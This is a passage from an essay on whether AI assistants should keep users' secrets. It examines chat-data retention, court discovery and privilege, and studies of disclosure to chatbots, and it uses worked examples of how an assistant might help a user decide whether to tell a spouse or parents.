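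This argument leaves out experiences like that of another of the 21. A relative's live-in boyfriend assaulted her repeatedly from the age of nine until she was 13. She told a friend, the friend told a teacher, and within a day her mother, the hospital and the police all knew. She would have "pulled the plug on the whole thing" if she could. But by the time of the interview, at 16, she was satisfied with how the criminal case was going. Supporters of mandatory reporting have cases like hers in mind. According to *Service Providers’ Attitudes Toward Mandatory Reporting of Intimate Partner Violence*, they also argue that the duty spares victims from having to report a partner themselves.

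An assistant is not a mandated reporter, but users who believe it might act are likely to edit what they tell it. This would be dangerous for the married man, because safe advice on cutting down depends on how much he really drinks, and it would be dangerous for the patient too. *Caught between confidentiality and compulsion*, a 2026 review of the conflict between law and ethics in psychotherapy, cites American studies in which people who knew of a therapist's duty to report were less likely to disclose suicidal thoughts or abuse.

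The argument for confidentiality no longer holds when danger is imminent. If someone is about to die, the chance of saving them outweighs the risk that later users will hear about the disclosure and keep quiet. But a company that adopts this exception has to tell users about it, including the people it is meant to protect. Nobody has counted both how many people such exceptions save and how many they deter from confiding.

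### The last person to tell

Most people who fall out with one confidant have another. A user who came to an assistant because no human could know may have nobody else, so a clumsy response does more harm. One of Lippy and colleagues' respondents described the result of a warning: "I talk to no one, there's no one I can trust."

This argument applies best to the sixteen-year-old and the woman, because the patient has a therapist and may yet tell the therapist more. Taken too far, it could excuse an assistant from ever saying anything unwelcome. A user's trust is valuable because it lets the assistant help, such as by correcting a mistake about alcohol withdrawal or explaining what a hotline does. Keeping the conversation pleasant is worth nothing if the user is planning to hurt a child.

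### Where the conversation goes

All this assumes that the conversation is confidential in the first place. Unlike a secret told aloud to a friend, a conversation with a chatbot is stored as a written record on a company's servers, and usually on the user's phone as well.

According to The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, OpenAI keeps conversations on ordinary personal accounts until the user deletes them. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they remove deleted conversations from their servers within 30 days in most cases. Both also offer a temporary mode, which Anthropic calls incognito. OpenAI also deletes temporary chats within 30 days, but it may keep deleted material if it has banned the account or if the law requires it. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise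 have erased, as Gross (2026) recounts in *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI*. That obligation ended in the autumn, but users who had deleted conversations that spring could not have known the order was coming.

OpenAI may also use conversations to train its models unless the user turns this off in the settings, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies. Deleting a chat later doesn't undo this. OpenAI's help pages describe an exception to deletion for material the company has already de-identified by removing the link to the user.

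Memory can carry a secret from one conversation into another. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled Americans about what they tell assistants. One had set up a nutrition persona, and when he asked the same assistant where he and a friend could have dinner, it objected that the place didn't fit his diet. Taheri and colleagues also cite an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of the entries without being asked, and 35% of the users had health information saved. If the married man's wife uses his account on the kitchen laptop to ask for a wine suggestion, the reply might mention that he is trying to cut down on drinking.

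Company staff may read some conversations, and not only before a Trusted Contact alert. OpenAI's reviewers also look for threats to other people, and OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation shows "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". But in 2025 the company said it directed suicidal users to professional help instead of contacting law enforcement, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. OpenAI (2025) says that when it alerts a teenager's parents, it shares only what they or emergency responders need to keep the teenager safe. Anthropic's wording is broader. The Washington Post reports that Anthropic will disclose limited information if it believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property, a phrase that does not exclude harm to oneself.

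The person most likely to read a user's secret often lives in the same house and doesn't need a warrant to read it. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can't open the teenager's conversations from their own account, but they can read them on an unlocked phone. The woman's partner already reads her messages.

### Police, courts and privilege

Government requests to OpenAI for user data are rare but rising. In *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) report that the company disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. They also found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. The number of investigations that used such logs must be higher, because police and litigants don't present everything they obtain.

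In criminal cases, the logs often come from the user's own phone, because people agree to a search. A student in Missouri let police look through his after someone had damaged 17 cars. They found that he had asked ChatGPT that night whether there was any way to know it was him. Companies themselves have also reported users. In one case where few people would want an assistant to keep the user's confidence, OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida man who had repeatedly described plans to rape and murder his former girlfriend. He later pleaded guilty to charges that included stalking her.

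Civil suits are a greater risk for people who have committed no crime. A 15-year-old boy sued four social media companies over his mental health, and his conversations with ChatGPT entered the public record because the defendants' lawyers used them. Williams Mullen's *AI Tools, Legal Advice and the Limits of Attorney-Client Privilege* (2026) explains that courts may order a party to hand over chat logs that are relevant, not privileged and proportionate to the needs of the case. If the married man ever fights his wife for custody, her lawyer would have an obvious reason to ask for his account of how much he drank.

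Privilege is the rule that keeps certain communications, such as those between client and lawyer, out of evidence. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York refused to extend it to Bradley Heppner, a financial executive who had discussed his possible defence against fraud charges with Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to consult it. NAAG (2026), the association of state attorneys general, adds in a brief that his data could be disclosed in response to legal process. A court in Texas, however, protected a consultation with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute, as Gil (2026) reports in the Hebrew article *You Consulted AI Before You Went to a Lawyer*. Both rulings concern legal advice, so even the Texas ruling would do little to protect somebody who had written about drinking or an affair.

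Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that conversations with AI should be protected like conversations with doctors and lawyers. Laura Abelson, who teaches evidence law at Southern Methodist University, told Waldvogel and De Vynck that courts are very unlikely to find such a privilege unless the law changes. Meanwhile, MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been defending itself against a privacy suit by arguing that the plaintiff accepted terms that let it disclose prompts to third parties.

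A privilege would help the husband in a custody case and the boy in his lawsuit. It would not by itself stop a company from reviewing a conversation or alerting someone, and it would not keep a partner who has the passcode from reading the conversation.

### How users handle the risk

Many users know some of this and confide anyway. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion apps such as Replika in early 2025 and found that they tended to trust the companion but doubt the company. One felt safer with Replika than with people because there was "no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody", which is true if telling means gossiping. Several used false names, and others withheld photographs or their full names. Some had given up worrying, and several worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it keeping too much.

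Taheri and colleagues found a similar split among their participants. Six treated the assistant as a discreet helper and found it easier to tell than people. Three had the company in mind and told the assistant less than they would tell a person they trusted. One of these three said he could be careful because he had a sighted spouse and a paid service to turn to. People with fewer alternatives may accept the risk.

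Warm, perceptive replies make it harder for users to be cautious. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans who had found a chatbot empathic. Almost all said they shared more when the chatbot seemed empathic, including details of grief and trauma, and most did nothing to protect their privacy. They opened up because it seemed to understand them and didn't judge them, even though they didn't think it had feelings. A few assumed that developers of an empathic chatbot would take better care of their data.

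These are people's own accounts, and Cao and colleagues recruited only users who had experienced empathy from a chatbot, so the interviews can't show how large the effect is. They do point to a problem for the confidential view, because the better an assistant listens, the more users are likely to tell it, and listening well doesn't protect the record of what they said.

### What an honest assistant would say about privacy

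An assistant should never promise secrecy. Given a prompt like Sophie Rottenberg's, it could agree to play a therapist while explaining that it can't guarantee confidentiality. It also shouldn't recite a list of subpoenas, reviewers and retention periods whenever someone sounds upset. Lippy and colleagues' figures on warnings suggest that this could make people hold back. Their respondents heard that the listener would have to report them, which is more alarming than hearing that a chat leaves a record, but a frightened person may not notice the difference.

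A better rule is to bring up privacy when the user asks, when the user seems to believe something false about it, or when exposure is a real danger in the situation they describe. The assistant should then name the most likely way the secret could get out, offer one or two things the user can do about it, and answer the original question in the same reply. Companies can put the general facts about privacy in the interface, where people can read them before they confide anything. Some of Cao and colleagues' participants wanted a password on sensitive conversations, and others wanted automatic deletion.

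The assistant should give the woman the warning first, because every further message adds to what her partner could find. It might write, "If he checks your phone, he could find this chat. Is there a device he can't get into?" It could mention temporary chats and add that clearing her history might make him suspicious. Then it should tell her that what she described is abuse. It can leave the police and the courts for later unless she brings them up.

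The sixteen-year-old mainly needs to know what his parents can find out. An assistant made by OpenAI could tell him that parents with a linked account can't read his conversations there, but may get an alert if the system detects signs of serious self-harm. Being gay is not a reason for an alert, and he may be relieved to hear that. The assistant could also tell him that anyone holding his unlocked phone can read the conversations. It should not claim to know how his account is set up.

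The assistant should give the married man the medical answer first. If it warns him about lawyers before he has said how much he drinks, he might understate the amount. Afterwards it can mention that memory may carry the subject into other chats, and show him how to turn memory off. If he mentions a separation, the legal risk is worth raising, along with advice to speak to a lawyer before he deletes anything. In a Michigan case that Waldvogel and De Vynck describe, a salesman's questions to ChatGPT about whether deleted emails could be recovered became evidence against him.

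All of these users can still share the substance of what they came to say. When Taheri and colleagues asked participants whether they had told an assistant about their disability, half first described an instruction, such as a request for a format that works with a screen reader, rather than a diagnosis. Someone with a secret can often do the same by saying how much they drink without naming their employer, or describing the weekend without naming the man. A good privacy warning would encourage people to leave out identifying details and keep the facts that the advice depends on.

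The patient who thinks about suicide is harder to answer. If the patient asks, "Will you tell anyone?", the assistant can't truthfully say no. It can say that the company's systems may flag a conversation about suicide, that staff may then read it, and that what happens next depends on the company and the account settings. It should say this briefly, then ask how bad things are today and what the patient is afraid would happen if the therapist knew. If the patient is in immediate danger, the question about today has to come first. Some patients will close the window when they hear the honest answer. A false promise might keep them talking longer, but if they found out it was false, they would have no reason to trust the assistant again.

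## The case for helping the user prepare to tell someone

Suppose the married man has had his medical question answered and has agreed to see a doctor about cutting down. He may still partly want his wife to know but have no idea how to begin. Neither telling him to talk to her nor dropping the subject helps him work out how.

On the third view, the assistant lets the user confide in it, helps with the problem he came with, and then offers to think through with him whether to tell anyone. It asks what he might lose by telling someone and helps him plan if he decides to go ahead. This is much more than mentioning the idea once, but the assistant accepts "no" or "not yet" as an answer, which someone who wanted to steer him would not.

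Some people already use AI to prepare to tell someone. For *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), Liu and Ishfaq interviewed 17 people in the United States, aged 18 to 25, who had mild or moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression. One man told a chatbot how somebody usually reacted to serious conversations, then asked for wording that would not set them off and a way to end the conversation if it went badly. A woman collected facts to show her family that what she was going through was real.

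### Working through the decision

The best-tested model for this kind of help is Honest, Open, Proud, a group programme for people with mental illness that Patrick Corrigan and colleagues developed in Chicago. Two people who have been mentally ill lead each group. The first session covers the pros and cons of telling someone, the second whom to tell and how much, and the third how to tell them. Three weeks later the group meets again to discuss what its members did or didn't say. An assistant could go through much of the same material with one person.

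To help a user prepare to tell someone, the assistant should start with what the user fears. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (Cox, 2025), a short paper on chatbots and other conversational software, argues that people hold back when the risks seem to outweigh the benefits, and that the risks they see depend on how they expect the listener to react. "How do you think she would react?" is therefore a better question than "Why haven't you told her?", which sounds like a reproach. The assistant should also ask what the user hopes will come of telling her, because people's goals affect how a disclosure goes, according to psychologists' disclosure processes model.

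The right help depends on what the user fears. One of Purohit and Heuer's participants thought it would be really embarrassing to raise sexual anxiety with a counsellor, and difficult even with a doctor. If saying it aloud is the hard part, handing over a note at the start of the appointment may be enough. Before revealing anything, the patient who fears forced hospital treatment could ask the therapist in general terms when they would send somebody to hospital.

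The next step is to separate likely consequences from unlikely ones, using what the user has seen, such as how the person they might tell has taken bad news before and what that person has said about others in the same position. An explicit threat is much stronger evidence than a vague dread. Other people's experiences can help too. Cox cites research by Sien and McGrenere in which people who had expected judgment felt less anxious after reading concrete stories about mental health. An assistant could point to published first-person accounts but should not invent any.

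The person closest to the user is not always the safest one to tell first. In *Stress and Coping During an HIV Cure-Related Trial*, a study of young women in Durban, counsellors recommended telling at least one trusted person. One woman chose her older sister and said she wasn't comfortable telling the rest of the family. Another told her partner that she had HIV, and the relationship ended. The assistant can ask the user whether the person they are considering has kept a secret before, whom that person would be tempted to tell, and whether the user depends on that person for money or a home.

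Users can also choose how much to tell. Someone can say "I've been having a bad time and I'm getting help" and leave the diagnosis for later. *Disclose with Care* (2026) presents an interview chatbot that picks out sensitive details after the conversation and lets people edit them, with or without AI help. An assistant could do something similar with a draft by asking which sentences the user would regret if the listener repeated them.

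The words should stay the user's own. Many of Liu and Ishfaq's participants disliked the idea of pasting in a message the AI had written, and one took only the phrases he liked so that "whatever I say is still my words". The user might then practise aloud. *Tough Talks virtual simulation HIV disclosure intervention for young men* (Stamp, Muessig and colleagues, 2024) describes an app, Tough Talks, that lets young men with HIV rehearse telling people by talking to digital characters. According to *The Impact of Generative Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, a review of AI tools for LGBTQ people, the app also covers the legal and ethical implications of not telling. An assistant should tell the user that a secret is not entirely their own business if it affects a sexual partner's health.

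Before the conversation, the user should know how to end it, where to go afterwards, and whom to call. If the user decides against telling, the assistant should accept this, return to the original problem, and not raise the subject again unless the user does or somebody is in danger. Nobody should go through these steps during an emergency, when a person may die without immediate help.

### Asking students to share their answers with a psychiatrist

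The closest experiment is Lee, Yamashita and Huang's *Designing a Chatbot as a Mediator for Promoting Deep Self-Disclosure* (2020), which Lee describes in full in his dissertation, *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (2021). The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because its chatbot followed a script and predated ChatGPT by two years.

Forty-seven students in Japan, none with an urgent mental health problem, talked with a chatbot for seven to ten minutes every evening for four weeks. The chatbot asked about their mood and their day. Every other evening in the first three weeks, it also asked sensitive questions on subjects such as family, money and depression. The students were in three groups, which differed in the small talk. One group of 16 had no small talk. With a second group of 15, the chatbot revealed a little about its invented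 life. With a third group of 16, it described deep feelings and past experiences, and sometimes spoke approvingly of a psychiatrist called Dr Yamamoto.

After three weeks, without advance warning, the chatbot told everyone that Dr Yamamoto worked locally and could help them if they needed it, then began taking them back through their earlier answers, two or three a day. They could send him each answer unchanged, edit it first, or not send it.

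| | No small talk | A little about its "life" | A lot about its "life" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers shared | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| Answers cut down | 19% | 8% | 6% |
| Answers expanded or clarified | 8% | 10% | 14% |
| Trust in the doctor (out of 7) | 5.0 | 5.1 | 6.1 |

Raters scored how deeply the students revealed information, thoughts and feelings. The scores did not differ significantly between what the students had told the chatbot and what they passed on. The third group revealed more of their feelings than the first, both before and after the doctor became involved.

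Some people made drastic cuts that these averages don't show. One woman had told the chatbot that an ex-boyfriend sexually abused her because he thought she was cheating, that she had been scared and desperate, and that she finally left him. She sent the doctor a single sentence saying that the abuse had happened. Lee worries that edits like hers, which usually removed the feelings, would make such a system less useful to clinicians. But editing also let the woman decide how much a stranger would know, and users preparing to tell someone ought to have that choice.

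The experiment is a fairly weak test of preparation. The chatbot never asked what the students were afraid of, and sharing meant approving text on a screen for a man they never met. Lee and his colleagues had no group that wrote to the doctor directly, so they could not tell whether the chatbot made anyone more open. The students also knew that researchers would read everything, and several saw the chatbot as a sort of questionnaire.

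Six students in the third group were taken aback by the surprise request. One "felt offended" because she had told the chatbot many secrets, believing that the conversation was just between the two of them. She calmed down and shared her answers, but an assistant should not draw out a secret and then propose a reader for it, and it should leave the telling to the user.

### When the chatbot talks to both partners

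Jiang, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolded Vulnerability*, used a much more capable chatbot, running on GPT-4.1, and also involved the listener. Each of 36 couples joined a group chat with the chatbot, with the partners in separate places. The chatbot asked each partner about a nearly perfect day, a dream they had never pursued, and something people often miss about them. Twelve couples got only these questions, and another twelve also got warmth and encouragement. For the last twelve, the chatbot did all of this and also prompted each listener to respond, for example by asking what they could do or say to help their partner feel more confident about the dream.

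Encouragement was enough to make people open up more. But couples felt significantly closer afterwards only if the chatbot had prompted the listeners. One participant in that group said they often felt supportive, but "it never occurred to me to say that". These couples also chatted for a median of 80 minutes, compared with 33 and 13 in the other groups, so the extra time may explain some of the difference. The sample was small for an effect of this size. Jiang and colleagues also limited the conversations to happy memories and hopes, avoiding conflict and trauma, so the study did not test how people respond to painful disclosures, such as learning that a spouse has been lying.

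The finding still matters for someone preparing alone. His wife will have had no preparation, and she may be sympathetic without knowing what to say. He can help her by telling her early on what he would like her to do.

### The married man and his wife

Once the man who drinks has promised to ring his doctor, the assistant might ask, "Would it help to think about whether your wife should know, or would you rather leave that alone?" He might say he isn't sure, because she would be nice about it and that's what makes it hard.

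"What do you picture her doing?"

"Checking the recycling," he writes. "She's a nurse. I'd be one of her patients."

The assistant asks whether she has ever treated him like that. He says she did when he hurt his back, but she stopped after a week because he asked her to. "Then she may well fuss, and she may stop if you ask," it replies. "Is there anything worse you're afraid of?" After a few minutes, he answers that she would work out that he has been lying to her for two years.

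"That could hurt her more than the drinking does," the assistant writes. "I don't know how she'd take it. Is there anyone it would be easier to tell first?" He supposes he could tell the doctor, since he has to go anyway.

The assistant asks what he would want his wife to know, and suggests he write it the way he would say it, even if it comes out wrong. He types, "I drink after you go to bed. Every night. I've seen the doctor. I was ashamed. Please don't look after me." The assistant changes none of this but points out that the last sentence gives her nothing to do. He replaces it with "Could you ask me on Sundays how it's going?"

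He says that if she's angry, he would promise her anything to make it stop. The assistant suggests telling her that he'll answer all her questions the next day, and then doing so. He says he won't tell her this week. "That's fine," it writes. "Shall we go back to what to do until your appointment?"

The assistant never said he should tell her, or that she would forgive him. He may never use what he wrote. But he has worked out that he is more afraid of her learning about the lying than about the drinking, and he has a doctor he can tell in the meantime.

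### The sixteen-year-old and his parents

The sixteen-year-old asked whether something was wrong with him. The assistant should first tell him that nothing is, and that may be all he wants.

If he does want to think about telling people, the assistant should first help him plan for a bad reaction. He needs a plan even if he never intends to tell his parents, because they could find out by accident. The assistant can ask where he would sleep that night, who could pick him up, and how he would reach that person without his phone. It should assume his parents are likely to carry out their threat, since they made it themselves, and not try to cheer him up with stories about parents who changed their minds.

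A safe person for him is someone who would keep the secret from his parents even under pressure. That rules out his cousin and probably the cousin's friends. A school counsellor might be safe, and he can find out first by asking, "If a student told you something personal, would you tell their parents?"

He should not draft a message to his parents. He may do better to practise a dull answer for when his mother asks about girlfriends. Anything he writes down could also expose him. One of Liu and Ishfaq's participants, who had much less to lose, routinely hid the sidebar listing his chats because he was scared of people looking at it.

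### Whether the method presumes that people should tell

A user who asked how to drink less might reasonably wonder why the assistant is asking about his wife. Once he has a script for telling her, he may also feel he is supposed to use it.

Some evidence suggests that helping people decide whether to tell someone need not push them towards telling. Rüsch, Schulz and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of the Peer-Led Honest, Open, Proud Programme for Self-Stigma*, randomly assigned 457 adults with mental illness in Germany to the programme plus usual care or to usual care alone. On a scale from 5 to 45, self-stigma was 1.83 points lower in the programme group after six weeks and 1.20 points lower after six months. The six-week effect is small, about the size that Rüsch and Kösters (2021) found by pooling earlier trials in *Honest, Open, Proud to support disclosure decisions and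 to decrease stigma's impact*. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how favourably they viewed telling family, friends or people at work.

Rüsch and colleagues take this as a sign that the programme helps people choose and doesn't make them keener on disclosure. That is a sensible interpretation, but they reached it after the results didn't match their prediction that attitudes to disclosure would become more positive. They also measured attitudes and did not count how many people told someone. Everyone in the trial had signed up for a programme about disclosure, which the man asking about alcohol has not done. The trial also excluded people whose only diagnosis was an alcohol or drug problem, partly because the stigma is different.

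So the assistant's first question, which offered to leave his wife out of it, is essential. If he had said yes, the conversation should have gone straight back to the drinking.

### Practice in place of telling

Sophie Rottenberg's mother thought ChatGPT worked as a release valve, and rehearsal could do the same. After a few good practice runs, a user may feel that he has dealt with the matter even though nobody else knows any more than before. The experiments with students and couples can't settle this, because in both the chatbot started the conversation, so participants didn't have to bring up the subject themselves.

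Practice may also be too easy. *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026) reports that researchers who rehearsed interviews with simulated people found the rehearsals so smooth that they had less chance to practise handling the difficulties real interviewees would bring. A man who rehearses with a simulated wife who hears him out is poorly prepared if his real wife leaves the room. If the assistant plays the wife at all, it should ask him how she behaves when upset, try one difficult reaction, and make clear that it is guessing.

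Most of Liu and Ishfaq's participants wanted the AI to withdraw gradually as they got better at coping, but one thought it should stop responding when the same question kept coming up. That seems harsh for somebody with a secret. The assistant could instead say, "We've practised this four times now. Is it really the words that are stopping you?" That requires remembering the earlier conversations, which is itself a privacy risk.

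Long preparation is riskiest for people who were about to tell someone anyway. They need only a quick look at the wording, and might lose their nerve if they spend an hour polishing it. Practising is less risky for someone who would otherwise have told nobody.

### Hearing only one side

The assistant has never met the wife, the parents or the partner. One of Liu and Ishfaq's participants said that people give AI only "a small snapshot" of what is going on. Another said that he felt more certain he was right when ChatGPT agreed with him, and that he told the other person they could ask ChatGPT.

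An assistant's praise for someone can be just as misleading. The students who heard the chatbot speak well of Dr Yamamoto for three weeks trusted him most, though they had never met him. The chatbot had also told them more about itself, so its praise may not fully explain their trust, but the result should make designers cautious. An assistant should not say that a wife sounds lovely and is bound to understand, or that a father sounds like a monster. It can ask the user what the person has done, say what that suggests, and admit what it can't know.

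This works badly when the user misjudges the danger. The woman whose partner hits her might think of telling his mother, who has always been kind to her. The assistant can ask what his mother would do if he demanded to know what the two women had talked about. It should also suggest that she speak to a domestic violence hotline before she tells anyone who knows him. Like the assistant, an advocate there will hear only her side, but the advocate can help her plan for what her partner might do. She can ask at the start of the call what the advocate would have to report.

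## Whether secrecy harms people and whether telling an AI relieves it

The married man's wife still doesn't know about his drinking. Someone who wanted him to tell her might say that every week of silence does him more harm. If secrecy is harmful in itself, an assistant that keeps his confidence helps to prolong the harm. But if the harm comes mostly from going over the secret alone, telling an assistant might remove much of it, and he could take his time telling her.

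### How often secrets come to mind

Psychologists used to study secrecy mainly as something people do in conversation. In a 1999 experiment, Smart and Wegner asked women with eating disorders to hide the disorder from the person they were talking to. This kind of hiding is tiring, perhaps because people have to watch for slips and hold them back at the same time. *The Experience of Secrecy* (Slepian, Chun and Mason, 2017) cites several works from this line of research, including a 2007 paper by Pachankis, as linking concealing a stigma to worse conversations, more anxiety and a lower opinion of oneself.

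Slepian and his colleagues suspected that much of the harm from secrecy happens outside conversation. They defined secrecy as the intention to keep information from at least one person, which someone can have while alone. In two of their ten studies, 400 adults recruited online reviewed a list of 38 common kinds of secret, from affairs and drug use to hobbies. On average, they were keeping about 13 of these and had told nobody about five of those. They estimated how often in the past 30 days they had hidden each secret from someone who wasn't supposed to know, and how often it had come to mind when that person wasn't there. The researchers asked similar questions of people in Central Park and people keeping a significant secret from a partner.

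| | People recruited | Times it came to mind | Times they hid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, first study | 200 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Online, second study | 200 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Central Park | 112 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Secrets from a partner | 150 | 13.1 | 7.0 |

In the online and Central Park studies, the more often a secret came to mind, the more people felt it had made their lives worse. How often they hid it made no further difference. Slepian, Halevy and Galinsky (2019) suggest that this is because someone who hides a secret successfully has met their goal, whereas a secret that keeps returning at the wrong moment may feel like a sign that something is wrong. The married man may suffer more from thinking about last night while he drives to work than from dodging his wife's questions.

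The effect was small, though. People rated each secret from −6 (it made my life worse) to 6 (it made my life better), and in the online studies, thinking about a secret ten more times a month was associated with a rating only 0.2 or 0.3 points lower. The average secret scored 0.2 in the first online study and −0.3 in the second, so by their own estimate most people's secrets hardly affected them. These averages include surprise parties as well as affairs and traumas, so they are weak evidence about someone whose one big secret is suicidal thoughts.

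### Whether secrecy causes the harm

People may dwell on a secret because they are miserable, then blame the secret for their misery. To separate the effect of secrecy from that of the event behind it, Slepian and colleagues compared secrets people still kept with ones they no longer kept. Current secrets came to mind about 1.6 more times a month. The extra thoughts accounted for a tiny difference in well-being, 0.04 points on the same scale. Secrecy may not have caused even that difference, because people choose which secrets to stop keeping.

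Researchers can learn more about cause by following people through the day. *The Nature and Consequences of Mind-Wandering to Secrets* followed 207 people, who reported their thoughts and feelings over a week. When a secret came to mind unbidden, they felt worse both at that moment and about two hours later. This pattern did not appear when they thought about the secret deliberately. The result is encouraging for using an assistant to help a user think a secret through, since that kind of thinking is deliberate. But Slepian's (2024) review of the field also describes evidence that negative emotion makes a secret more likely to come to mind later, so bad moods and intrusive thoughts may each cause the other.

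The evidence is weaker over longer periods. *How Much Is It Weighing on You?*, which developed a scale for the burden of a secret, found that burdened people were more distressed. It found no link over time between burden and flourishing, meaning a sense that one's life is meaningful and going well. People who felt strong outside pressure to reveal a secret were more anxious and depressed at the time, but the pressure did not predict whether they got worse.

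Some of the apparent harm of secrecy may come from the traits of people who hide things. Larson (2015) pooled studies of self-concealment, the general habit of hiding distressing information about oneself, and found links with 18 other traits and outcomes, including psychological and physical health. But people with this habit also tend to manage their emotions badly and to fear opening up. Slepian notes that once researchers account for such differences, keeping a secret may do no harm, and may even help by sparing someone the consequences of revealing it. The sixteen-year-old, whose secrecy keeps him housed, could well be an example.

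Nobody can randomly assign people to keep a serious secret for years, so it will be hard to settle whether secrecy causes harm. The studies do give an assistant reason to care about a user who can't stop thinking about a secret. They give it much less reason to tell the married man that silence is damaging his health, and the danger from his drinking is better established.

### Why confiding in a person helps

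Slepian distinguishes between confessing, which means telling a secret to the person you were keeping it from, and confiding, which means telling it to a third party. Telling an assistant is much closer to confiding. In an article for Scientific American, Slepian explains that people who confide a secret have to hide it from everyone else as often as before, but that it comes to mind less often at irrelevant moments. If the man told his brother about the drinking, he would still have to hide it from his wife.

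Catharsis alone doesn't explain the benefit of confiding. In studies by Slepian and Moulton-Tetlock (2019), people who received support from a confidant felt better able to cope with the secret and dwelt on it less. These findings are correlational too, and people usually choose their confidants with care, so telling whoever was nearest might not bring the same benefit. But they suggest that the reply matters, and that an assistant would have to offer support as well as let somebody type.

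### What an assistant can supply

The easiest thing for an AI assistant to provide is relief from the strain of keeping a secret, since even writing about it in a notebook can provide some. Unlike a notebook, an assistant can also ask questions, which can help a user describe the problem more clearly, as they did for the married man.

An assistant can also give advice. People like compassionate confidants, but Slepian reports that they also like assertive ones, who push them towards doing something useful. An assistant that only sympathises would not give them that push. In the surveys by Shi and colleagues, people on average expected equally good advice from a chatbot and a human stranger, but those who chose the chatbot expected its advice to be better.

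Acceptance is harder for a chatbot to provide. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* applies a standard theory of intimacy, which holds that people feel close to someone when they reveal something about themselves and the reply makes them feel understood, validated and cared for. The feeling depends on how the reply seems to the person receiving it, so a chatbot could in principle produce it. But the man may reasonably doubt what the chatbot's acceptance is worth, because it would have been equally kind to almost anyone, whereas his wife has something to forgive and could refuse. The chatbot's kindness also only reduces the effect of the stigma he expects from people.

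An assistant may still be able to reduce shame. In four studies of 800 people with more than 10,500 secrets, Liu, Kalokerinos and Slepian (2023) found that people felt less able to cope with secrets they were ashamed of. Shifting their view of the secret away from shame made them feel more able to cope, which is stronger evidence of causation than most studies in this field provide. An assistant can help a man who has lied to his wife move from "I'm a disgusting person" to "I did something I regret, and next time I could do this instead." The same approach would be wrong for the sixteen-year-old or the woman whose partner hits her, because neither has done anything to regret.

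The main reason for steering users towards people is practical help, most of which an assistant can't give, though it can find a clinic's number or draft a letter.

### Experiments on telling a chatbot

In the best-known experiment on whether a machine can serve as a listener, every participant chatted online with a person, but half were told that their partner was a chatbot. Participants discussed either something that was worrying them or their schedule for the day. Ho, Hancock and Miner published the experiment in 2018, when chatbots were too crude to respond well to feelings, and Ho describes it in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*.

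People who talked to a partner about a worry felt better, more optimistic, more understood and warmer towards the partner than people who talked about their schedule. They disclosed as much and benefited as much when they believed the partner was a chatbot, so that belief alone need not cancel the relief.

*Replika in the Metaverse*, a paper on the ethics of companion apps, reports that 98 people took part. That is about 25 in each of the four combinations, too few to rule out a modest difference between the listeners. Ho also stresses that the benefits were immediate and that the experiment assumed a chatbot could reply as well as a person. Language models have largely removed the second worry. But the participants were apparently willing to discuss their concern with a human stranger, which our users are not willing to do.

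*Digital Confessions* (Croes et al., 2024) compared human and chatbot partners in an experiment with 286 people and also varied how much empathy the partner showed. People rated their disclosures as equally intimate with either partner. They feared judgment less from the chatbot but trusted the human more, and these two feelings may have offset each other. Only their sense of anonymity directly affected how intimately they disclosed. People might therefore confide as much in a human who seems anonymous as in a chatbot.

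People do not always find a chatbot less judgmental than a human. *Judgmental Bot* (Raimi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on mental health screening, and in all of them participants found a text chatbot more judgmental than a human professional. Screening may be a special case, because its purpose is to assess the user. People may also expect less judgment from a mental health professional than from a stranger or a relative.

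### The AI label and the user's choice

People often prefer short sympathetic replies written by language models to those written by humans, including doctors. Shi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that put the advantage at about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. But in most of these studies, the readers didn't know who had written the reply. When researchers label a reply as AI-generated, people tend to find it less empathic and less satisfying.

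PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports that the way a chatbot is presented also affects how much people tell it. The researcher interviewed there says the effects are not dramatic and warns that people judge a humanlike chatbot more harshly if it disappoints them. Even so, an assistant shouldn't present itself as human, because a user who chose it for not being a person would be upset to be told that it was one.

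These users may like knowing that they are talking to an AI. Shi and colleagues tested this by asking people to choose between an AI and a human stranger, then assigning partners at random. Everyone knew which kind of partner they had. After exclusions, the study included 944 people, who each talked about a recent emotional experience for five minutes with a person, GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.6.

Preference made a large difference, but only when the partner was an AI. People who wanted an AI and got one were 1.2 points more satisfied than those who wanted an AI but got a human, and 1.3 points more satisfied than those who wanted a human and got one. They also felt more empathy from their partner than either group did. People who wanted a human but got an AI did not rate its empathy significantly higher than others rated their human partners' empathy. When Shi and colleagues had a language model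 grade the AI's replies, the replies scored as equally empathic whether or not the user had wanted an AI, so the difference lay in how people received them.

This supports the confidential view, since people who tell an assistant a secret have usually chosen to use one. It also suggests that earlier averages understate how much these people benefit from a chatbot and overstate how much everyone else does.

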